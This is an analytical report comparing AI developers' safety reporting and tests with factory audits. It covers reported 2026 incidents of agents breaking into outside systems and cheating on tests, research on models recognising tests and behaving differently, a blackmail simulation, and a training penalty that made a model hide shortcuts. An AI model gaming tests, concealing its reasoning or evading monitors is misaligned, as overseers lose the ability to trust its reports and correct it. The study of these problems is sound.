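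The incidents of 2026 don't refute Anthropic's claim, because it concerned older models and none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. But the claim was narrow, since Anthropic explicitly excluded lesser faults, such as a model cheating on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. In July 2026, another company's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in an attempt to cheat on a test. Anthropic had good reasons to assess catastrophic risk separately, but faults it excluded as minor can lead to serious incidents when models are more capable.

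In a broader review, METR came closer to predicting a later incident. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and some non-public information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, after METR's warning was public. It did not quite fit this description, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but hundreds of them then spent days on a project that nobody at the company had approved or noticed.

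The terms of that review still favoured the companies. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary, they could remove material METR wanted to use, but had no power to approve the final report. Any of them could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. To their credit, all four stayed, but readers of future editions won't know whether an absent company refused, withdrew or was never invited.

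In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring to more of its work.

### Concealment and ignorance

A developer may report no problems because it hid them or because it failed to find them. Its detection rate d, the share of real problems that appear in its reports, is f × r, where f is the share it finds and r is the share of those it reports.

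Suppose one developer finds only 30% of its serious problems but publishes all of those, while another finds 60% and publishes half. Both disclose 30% of their serious problems. If 30 of every 100 developers had a serious gap, about 23% of clean reports would be wrong in either case. Readers should therefore trust the first developer's report no more than the second's. The difference does matter when deciding what to fix. Protecting whistleblowers and limiting a developer's control over publication can increase the share of known problems that gets published, but finding more problems requires a more thorough search.

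The 2026 incidents are fairly encouraging about r, especially at Anthropic. The two organisations it reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police had dismissed the false tip as spam, so Anthropic could probably have said nothing about either without being found out. It also corrected its July explanation in a way that made its models look worse. OpenAI's July disclosure is weaker evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI might soon have had to admit its role anyway. Still, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and it later published a list of warnings it had missed, which nobody outside the company could have compiled.

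This reading is limited because the public knows only about disclosed incidents, and successful concealment would leave no trace. Disclosure can also benefit the developer. Anthropic's first report listed ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, all favourable to Anthropic.

The evidence about f is worse. Before July, Anthropic had held records of serious break-ins for months without anyone reading them closely enough. It had also based its safety claims partly on tests whose isolation it had not properly checked. At OpenAI, some staff knew that agents were communicating and had gained control of an internal service, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what the communication meant. If those leaders had approved a statement in early July that the test environment was secure, they would have been honest but wrong, and colleagues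 could have corrected them.

Concealment would mean that the people making a claim knew it was false. None of the published timelines shows this, but the developers wrote most of those timelines, and METR was not allowed to examine how OpenAI had responded. A stronger test would compare internal messages with public statements from the same days. A court or regulator could demand those messages, but an invited reviewer usually sees only what the developer agrees to show.

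Ignorance seems to explain more of the omissions in AI developers' reports than in factories' reports. A factory manager who sends teenagers to hide in a cellar during an audit knows about them. Nobody at Anthropic told Claude to send the police a false tip, and the company's staff had no reason to expect it. This makes developers look more honest than many factories, but because they can't report problems they haven't found, their clean reports aren't much more reliable.

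Harsh reactions to disclosure could also do damage. Anthropic chose to search 141,006 test runs, and no factory-style inspector would have noticed if it had searched none. A developer that expects only punishment for what it finds can lower its risk of punishment by searching less, without lying. But if disclosure has no consequences, developers have less reason to prevent the next incident. One way to address both problems is to be lenient when a developer finds a problem quickly and reports it itself, and much stricter when outsiders find it first or the developer had ignored its own alerts.

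Readers can also check where a developer looked for problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, reported no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources during evaluations. That is reassuring about those tools, but the four break-ins all happened in exercises built by an outside partner, where the models had an open internet connection and therefore no sandbox to break out of.

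## Experiments on whether AI models behave the same when tested

A system card consists largely of test results, which predict how a model will behave in ordinary use only if it behaves much the same way in tests. Many models can tell tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. This ability makes a safety result misleading only when the model behaves better or worse because it has recognised the test.

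The arithmetic for factory audits applies here too. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious fault, and a test exposes 80% of such faults in models that don't recognise they are being tested. About 8% of clean results are then wrong. If models recognise half the tests and never show the fault in those, the detection rate drops to 40%, and about 20% of clean results are wrong. If recognition suppresses the fault only one time in five, the detection rate is 72%, and about 11% of clean results are wrong. Researchers therefore need to know both how often models recognise tests and how much recognition changes their behaviour, but they have far more data on how often it happens.

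### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as public chats and coding sessions. It scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

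The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than their predecessors, and Anthropic's improved most, from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably recognise tests at least as well.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. That assumes the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check. A set of questions that works well for one model can also understate another's ability by up to 0.08, about the gap between some generations of models. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those by other models, so the choice of "real"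 transcripts can change which model appears most aware.

### What models mention unasked

Researchers can also read a model's answers and written reasoning, and count how often it says, without being asked, that it might be being tested. AISI did both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research.

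Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and larger model, did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. When AISI asked both models directly, however, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use, so its lower rates do not show that it was easier to test.

Training can greatly change how often a model's output mentions testing. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that on one set of tests, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The finished model's replies to its testers included "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025).

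A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six models whose internal workings are public. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. They built a probe from the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt. The probe could score how test-like any other prompt was.

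In all six models, the best version of the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to such questions showed no sign that it suspected a test. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention testing in its answer (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). The probe may partly measure the difference in style between chats and test questions. But mentions of testing increased when the researchers artificially shifted the models' activity towards the "evaluator" side, so the probe seems to detect something relevant.

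Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement because Anthropic does not release the model's internals.

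Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. Readers went without that assessment, but the refusal was more useful to them than an unreliable report of no problems would have been.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail someone in a simulation. It did so in 6% of the runs where it said it was in a test, and in 54% of those where it said it wasn't. The gap is worrying, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. A model might also choose an action first and then describe the situation to match.

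A better experiment changes only the model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. The models acted covertly more often, for example by withholding information they should have disclosed, when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. Neither change had a complete effect, and Hobbhahn said the team did not fully know why. One possibility is that a model still recognises the test after researchers delete the sentence saying so.

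*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that researchers had trained to show a harmless, easily counted habit, the "marker", in tests. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test models that are already in use. The model was built to react to tests, so the experiment can't show how strongly ordinary models react. But it does show that just labeling a scenario "deployment" may not remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

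*Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, found that Google's Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was contrived. An action in a simulation harms nobody, so a model may treat the scenario as a game. Test results can therefore overstate how dangerous a model is, as well as understate it.

A model can also mistake real life for a test, as Claude did when it broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* suggests that such a false belief may itself be an alignment failure if the model holds on to it against the evidence. The break-ins made Anthropic less certain, so it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

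### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally made a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour during one training run. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly, but it also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

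Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Based on these figures, if the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, it would have taken roughly 126 in the same number of tasks at the end.

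| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The actual number of shortcuts rose by a quarter, but the number found in the model's reasoning fell slightly, from 89 to 80. A simple search of the reasoning for words about shortcuts would have been even more misleading, showing a 61% fall.

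Google's penalty had an effect similar to coaching in factories. When a manager teaches workers to say they never work overtime, this changes what the auditor hears but not the hours they work. The penalty likewise changed the model's account of its work far more than it improved the work. This happened without anyone at Google telling the model what to say, because training favoured reasoning that did not incur the penalty.

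This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any product. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the first model to stop mentioning them. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, because a model may discover more of them during training anyway. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Factory auditors keep interviews confidential for a similar reason.

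### A recognised test and an announced visit

When a model shows evaluation awareness, the test is in some ways closer to an unannounced audit than to an announced one, because the model gets no advance notice and has to work out from the task itself that it is being tested. Similarly, in an unannounced audit, a factory manager may realise from a visitor's requests that she is an auditor. The factory has had no time to prepare, but everyone there can still watch what they say.

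However, training can give a model something like advance notice of a test. If a developer trains a model on scenarios similar to its safety tests, the model may learn both to recognise them and to respond well to them. Good results are then weak evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. A factory that the same firm has audited several times has a similar advantage.

Notice has a small measured effect on factory audits, around 10%, but this is a poor guide to the size of the problem for AI. A factory can fix or hide only some of its faults in a few weeks, whereas a model can change its behaviour completely from one reply to the next. Recognising the test can therefore matter much more in a test of how a model behaves than notice does in an audit. It matters less in a test of what a model can do, because it doesn't let the model solve problems beyond its ability, though the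 model could still perform below its ability.

The comparison with factory audits is weakest on intent. A coached worker knows how many hours she works and fears for her job if she says so. A model may behave differently in tests without meaning to deceive anyone, because its training may have rewarded caution whenever a question looked like an exam. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Models that researchers had trained to be more sycophantic, meaning eager to match what people seem to expect, became better at detecting signs of a test. In one open model, strengthening the internal features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming.

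This doesn't rule out scheming, and a reader of a system card is misled whether the cause is scheming or habit. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. An anonymous hotline helps a frightened worker, but it can't correct a model's habit. However, researchers can run a model through the same test a thousand times with one sentence changed, which no auditor can do with a factory.

### Realistic tests and data from real use

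Developers and outside testers mostly respond by making tests harder to recognise. For example, AISI adapted Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the users and computer systems that another model deals with. AISI made the simulated setting resemble Claude Code, a real programming product, and compared the results with its staff's use of that product.

This worked well with ordinary programming tasks. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did no better than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models for which AISI published this comparison could pick out the sabotage tests. Souly and colleagues explain that a model can recognise a test by its setting or by its task. Better simulation makes the setting convincing, but the task may still look suspicious because few people have yet asked a model to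 do anything like it in real life.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reached a similar conclusion from tests of several open models, finding that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. This limits what more convincing file names and emails can achieve. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same strange tasks also turn up in real use, a model would be just as suspicious there, so the test would still represent its behaviour fairly.

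AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. It called this initial evidence in favour of Opus 4.5, but warned that it might have missed a model that sabotages research only when confident it won't be noticed. The result is stronger evidence than a clean score on an obviously artificial test, but it doesn't rule out sabotage by these models.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed another approach, which is to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have a new model write its own. This lets the developer see how the new model would respond to a genuine request before releasing it. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in such conversations and found that the conversations still carried traces of the original model. Those traces can distort comparisons of how much different conversations seem like tests.

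Real conversations are also a poor place to look for rare dangers. If a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation in 100,000, a developer has to examine about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. And past conversations contain only what people have asked older models to do, so they can't show how a new model would use abilities the older ones lacked. Developers still need artificial tests for those cases, although these are the tests a model can most easily recognise.

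Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety test's result together with how recognisable the test is. A reader could then discount a perfect score on a test that every model recognises as a test. OpenAI moved some way towards this in September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence against the findings on evaluation awareness. It also clarified which alignment tests its staff had built only after training the model. Those tests deserve more trust than the others, because the model can't have trained on them.

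## Field trials and programmes that made factory checks more accurate

To find out what makes factory audits more accurate, researchers need many similar sites audited under different rules, and a second measurement to check the auditors' reports against. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat had both. It covered pollution rather than working conditions, but it measured how many clean reports were wrong, which researchers studying social audits could only guess.

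### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the law has required plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends the results to the state's pollution control board. The plants, the auditors and the board all told researchers that the results were unreliable, even though an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the samples. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

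Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the board randomly picked 233 of 473 plants for a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
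- Engineers from independent colleges backchecked 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

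The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers backchecked some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare both systems with independent measurements.

Audits under the old system were very inaccurate. For particulates, the harmful dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while backchecks found that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors who made up a number apparently chose one that was low enough to pass but not so low that it looked suspicious.

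Out of 100 such plants, 59 broke the limit, but the auditors reported only 7 as over it and gave the other 93 a clean report. If all 7 really were over the limit, the other 52 violators received clean reports, so 56% of the clean reports were wrong. If any of the 7 were false alarms, the share was higher. An official who knew only that 59% of plants broke the limit would have learned almost nothing from a clean report, because it lowered the chance of a violation by at most three percentage points.

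Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29 of every 100 readings under the old rules and about 5 under the new ones. Backchecks in the old system found 44 of every 100 readings over the limit. If the same was true of plants in the new system, the share of over-limit readings that auditors caught rose from at most 35% to at most 88%, and the share of passed readings that were actually over the limit fell from at least 34% to at least 9%.

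The new system changed how auditors reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a plant under the new rules. Some misreporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

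Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. In a later summary for policymakers, Duflo and colleagues put the fall at 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

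The dirtiest plants reacted most because the board was most likely to penalise them severely if auditors reported honestly. When its own inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, the board ordered or threatened closure in under 10% of cases. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

### Which part of the new system worked

Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately.

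Auditors in the new system began to be paid for accuracy at the start of the second year. The pollution they reported at plants in that system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling throughout the first year. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. Something else might have changed at the same time, but the simplest explanation is that auditors became more careful when accuracy affected their fee. The evidence that backchecks improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had never expected a backcheck at plants in the old system seem to have reported more accurately there after the engineers turned up at one of them.

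Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors had received a higher fee without backchecks, they could have kept the money and continued to invent numbers. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in business even with engineers checking the auditors' work. And if randomly assigned auditors had still been paid less than the samples cost, they would have had to skip some samples.

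The full bundle of changes in Gujarat had a far larger effect than the payer alone had in social audits. Social auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid, though even those paid by the buyer usually face no backchecks. If changing the payer had made the same difference in Gujarat, auditors who reported 35% of violations would have reported about 38%, whereas the full bundle raised the figure to as much as 88%. The two studies cover different kinds of violation, so the exact gap means little, but changing only who pays would probably bring a small improvement.

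The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. In the old system, the researchers chose plants for backchecks partly because their auditors worked under both systems, so the 59% may not be typical of all 240 plants.

Social auditors would find some of this method hard to copy. A second auditor can count the fire exits again or recalculate wages, but a worker who has learned a false answer will probably repeat it to the second auditor. For reports of harassment, a private telephone survey would be a better backcheck than another interview at the factory.

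### Failing grades at Gap, with and without a threat

The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity. A brand can only stop ordering from a supplier, and many experts have advised brands not to threaten even that. They argue that most violations come from poor management, that suppliers need help more than punishment, and that threats destroy the trust suppliers need to ask for help.

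Until mid-2016, the American clothing retailer Gap warned factories that failed an audit that their conditions were unacceptable and helped them fix the problems. After that, Gap's buying department also told these factories that they could lose their orders. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) compared the two periods, using audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

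In the last years of the cooperative approach, 64% of the factories that failed an audit passed the next one. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the approach's success, since some factories fail because the auditor came on an unusually bad day, and would have done better next time anyway.

Amengual and Distelhorst therefore compared factories just below the pass mark with factories just above it. Two factories a point apart on either side of the mark are very similar, but only one gets a failing grade. If that factory then improves more than the other, the grade and its consequences are the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

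| Period | What followed a failing grade | Effect on the next audit score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Help | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016, new scoring system | Help | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Help and a threat to orders | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

Help alone had no measurable effect. With the threat added, a failing grade raised a factory's next score by 0.8 standard deviations and made the factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass. The evidence that the threat made the difference is good but not conclusive. The firm finding of no effect comes from the years before 2015, when Gap scored factories differently. The middle period used the same scoring system as the last one, but it had too few audits to rule out an effect of 11.6 points.

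The threat also worked only on long-standing suppliers. Factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years improved by about 26 points, while newer suppliers hardly reacted. Gap is an unusually powerful customer and often buys more than a third of a factory's output. The same threat from a small brand might have no effect.

A factory's audit score can rise because the factory has become safer or because it has become better at hiding problems, and Plambeck and Taylor's model predicts that heavier penalties will sometimes lead to more hiding. Gap's own staff did most of these audits. To test the result, Amengual and Distelhorst repeated the analysis with audits by Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. Better Work's auditors always arrive unannounced and mostly don't know how Gap grades factories. Their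 audits also showed large improvements after a failing grade, but only once Gap had added the threat.

That makes concealment a less likely explanation, although this second estimate is based on only about 40 audits and could be anywhere from 6 to 53 points. Better Work's auditors also can't detect everything, and nobody rechecked their audits. Gap's threats probably improved working conditions, but the study doesn't show that they made audit reports more accurate.

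However, the way Gap scores factories may make its audits more accurate. Its auditors look for more than 700 kinds of violation, each worth a different number of points, and learn the score only when they enter their findings at the office. An auditor can't easily steer a factory to a narrow pass without knowing how its score compares with the pass mark. Amengual and Distelhorst found no cluster of factories just above Gap's pass mark, whereas in Gujarat, where every auditor knew the limit, most particulate readings were just below it. The same caution applies to AI developers that set their own limits, as xAI did for how often its models may lie, because they know what result they need.

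### Does cooperation work better?

*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) seems to contradict the Gap results. It examined 8,677 audits at 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries and concluded that suppliers improve more when buyers take a cooperative approach. On average, auditors reported 22% fewer violations than at the previous visit.

In this study, though, "cooperative" means only that the buyer had announced the audit. Hugill and colleagues treat the announcement as a sign of trust because the auditors and brand managers they interviewed said that surprise visits feel like policing. Violations fell 23% by the next visit after an announced audit and 19% after an unannounced one, a difference of about 0.3 violations per factory.

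The two studies can both be right, because whether a buyer announces its visits is separate from whether it threatens to cancel orders. Gap announced its visits and still made that threat, while another buyer could arrive unannounced and only offer advice. Hugill and colleagues did not measure threats, and Amengual and Distelhorst did not compare announced and unannounced visits.

The four-point difference may also have a cause other than trust. Buyers decided which audits to announce, and they may have sent surprise auditors to the suppliers they distrusted most. Those suppliers could be slower to improve for other reasons. Hugill and colleagues point out that one obvious bias would shrink the difference. If a factory hides problems before an announced audit, the auditor starts with a falsely low count of problems, which makes any later improvement look smaller.

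After announced audits, suppliers also improved more by the next visit when the best-trained member of the audit team had taken about 13 courses instead of 7. Extra training had no clear effect after surprise audits. Perhaps managers who are expecting a visit have the right people and records ready, which leaves them time to ask a knowledgeable auditor how to solve a problem.

Auditors seem to find around 10% more violations on surprise visits to factories that have been audited before, while announced visits may lead to slightly faster repairs, so a brand has to choose which matters more. Someone who only wants to know whether a report is true has no reason to prefer announced visits.

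### Publishing the results in Cambodia

Most buyers keep audit reports confidential, but a programme in Cambodia has published some of its findings. Better Factories Cambodia, the forerunner of Better Work, began in 2001 after a trade agreement in which the United States linked import quotas to better working conditions. Garment factories must take part to get an export licence, and by January 2015 the programme was monitoring 536 of them, according to Human Rights Watch.

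The programme published results about individual factories until 2006. It later resumed publication in stages, and the first results appeared online in March 2014. The public could then see whether each factory complied on 21 basic issues, such as unlocked emergency exits, correct minimum wages and the absence of child labour. The programme also named the worst factories, those whose average on a longer list of 52 issues was more than two standard deviations below the mean.

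*Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) compared published issues with unpublished ones. A change in the economy or a new law should have affected compliance on both, whereas publication should have affected mainly the published issues. Compliance on the 21 published issues rose by between 2.6 and 4.5 percentage points relative to the unpublished ones, while average compliance across all questions fell from 91% in 2013 to 89% in 2017.

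By contrast, compliance at the factories publicly named as the worst fell by 3.6 points relative to the rest. Part of the fall may be due to selection, because factories that deteriorated in those years were more likely to be named, but there is no sign that public shaming led them to improve. Many of the named factories were small and closely resembled others that had gone out of business. Robertson suggests that they lacked the money and the customers to improve. Among factories with poor compliance, those that supplied a reputation-conscious buyer did much better than those that did not.

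The gain on the 21 issues is also somewhat uncertain. Robertson searched the data for turning points in compliance and found none in early 2014, although two of the weakest areas, emergency preparedness and bonuses, began to improve within about a year of that date. Factories may also have moved effort from unpublished issues to published ones. If so, losses on the unpublished issues offset part of the gain of 2.6 to 4.5 points, and workers benefited less overall. An AI developer that publishes a fixed list of test results could shift its effort in the same way.

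The quality of the monitoring also matters, because publication spreads errors as well as facts. Better Factories Cambodia's monitors arrive unannounced, work at least in pairs and rarely inspect the same factory twice, which should help. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia* reports that workers had many concerns about how the monitoring was done. Labour activists also complained that the programme had no power to enforce its findings and did not reveal which brands bought from which factory, so a reader who learned that a factory had locked exits would not know which brands to complain to.

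Hugill and colleagues found that suppliers improved more in countries with a freer press and more non-governmental organisations per person. A one-standard-deviation difference on their combined measure of the two, roughly the gap between Vietnam and the Philippines, went with an improvement of about 33% instead of 22%. These countries differ in many other ways, but the result fits the idea that a bad finding matters more if somebody outside the company can use it.

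### Safety committees in Bangladesh

Workers are in a factory all year, while an auditor visits for a day or two. After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee, with half its members drawn from the workforce. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* tested what happens when buyers enforce this rule, and found gains only at better-managed factories.

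The law had done little by itself. When Boudreau's team first visited, all but one of the factories had a committee on paper, and the buyers' own organisation had verified this about three months earlier. But one committee in ten had never met and another 16% had met only once, which an auditor who checked only the list of members would have missed.

Boudreau randomly assigned 41 factories to immediate enforcement and 43 to a later start. At each factory in the first group, the buyers' organisation trained committee members for two days, approved a plan of required activities, and monitored the committee for six months. Factories had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity. The organisation followed up with phone calls and inspections, some unannounced. Factories that repeatedly failed to respond moved closer to losing their buyers.

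Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the other factories, mainly because committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations. Both effects are modest. Several months later, the committees were still more active, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

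A factory's own injury figures can be misleading. Where committees were stronger, the share of workers who visited the factory clinic fell by 15% to 16%, which suggests that fewer people were getting hurt or ill. Yet the factories' official injury registers recorded slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones. Boudreau had predicted this might happen, because workers report more injuries when they feel safe doing so. A buyer that judged factories by their registers would have concluded that the committees made work more dangerous.

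Boudreau also guarded against deception in ways that most auditors don't. Her team did its own safety inspections and interviewed 20 randomly selected workers at each visit. It planned to leave some areas, such as the bathrooms, until the final visit, to see whether managers had tidied up only what the researchers had already looked at. An administrative error spoiled this plan at 14 factories. In a supplement to the paper, Boudreau (2024) notes that false answers would distort the result only if the programme itself changed how truthful people were, because the comparison would still be fair if managers at both groups of factories exaggerated equally.

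The trial is good evidence that buyers can make a rule work if they enforce it closely and together. It doesn't show that committees make audits more accurate, because Boudreau did not compare audit reports with the conditions her team found. The improved communication between workers and managers may also help auditors, but she did not test this. There were also too few factories, and deaths were too rare, to show whether committees prevent fatal accidents.

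### The Accord and the Alliance

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety ran that programme. Twenty-nine mostly North American companies formed the Alliance in 2013 because they would not join the Accord, the agreement between mainly European buyers and trade unions. According to Boudreau, several American retailers objected to the unions' role and to a clause that subjected buyers to binding arbitration.

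That clause makes the Accord unlike the other programmes here, because a buyer that broke its commitments risked a ruling against it. Gap could threaten its suppliers, but no supplier, worker or union could enforce Gap's promises. The Accord also sent independent engineers into factories, published their reports, gave workers a way to complain about safety, and required buyers to help fund repairs. A factory owner who can't afford a fire door has a strong reason to hide that it is missing, but less reason if the buyer helps pay for it.

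The Alliance had no unions among its members and relied more on the power of its buyers. It covered 600 to 700 factories with about 1.2 million workers, and required every factory to undergo building inspections and make repairs. A factory that refused lost all 29 customers at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories over five and a half years. Four factories dropped out of Boudreau's trial, three of them because the Alliance had suspended them for making too little progress on repairs.

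Joint suspension also makes it harder for a supplier to escape a strict auditor, because most large buyers act on the results of the same inspection. The Accord and the Alliance together covered 60% to 70% of Bangladesh's garment sector, and the government, with support from the International Labour Organization, was responsible for the rest.

A difference in results between the two programmes could come from binding arbitration and unions, or from the factories themselves. Buyers chose which programme to join, and European and North American buyers may have used different kinds of factory to begin with.

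The Multifabs factory shows that thorough inspections and public reports don't guarantee quick repairs. More than two years after the Accord's first inspection, almost half of the hazards its engineers had listed were still unrepaired. But this is a single factory, known because people died there, so it is weak evidence about the average factory.

Reforms that gave workers more power also met resistance in Bangladesh. Factory owners strongly opposed the law on safety committees, which they saw as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the rules for carrying it out, despite heavy pressure from abroad.

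The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned. Of its 29 members, 22 joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023. Nirapon requires factories to take part in a similar committee programme.

### Ranking the features

The table ranks these features by how good the evidence for them is, which is a different question from how well they work.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | Result |
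|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, a fixed fee from a pool, backchecks and pay for accuracy, all together | Randomised trial with independent measurements | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% |
| 2 | Close enforcement by many buyers at once | Randomised trial at 84 factories | Compliance rose by 0.22 standard deviations and safety by 0.16; audit accuracy not tested |
| 3 | A threat to orders after a failed audit | Comparison of factories just above and below the pass mark | Next score rose by 0.8 standard deviations; audit accuracy not tested |
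| 4 | A new auditor, better training, surprise visits, payment by the buyer | Repeated audits of the same factories | Auditors reported more violations, by amounts from 2% per training course to about 30% for a new auditor |
| 5 | Publication of results | Comparison of published and unpublished issues | Compliance rose by 2.6 to 4.5 points, but not at the worst factories |
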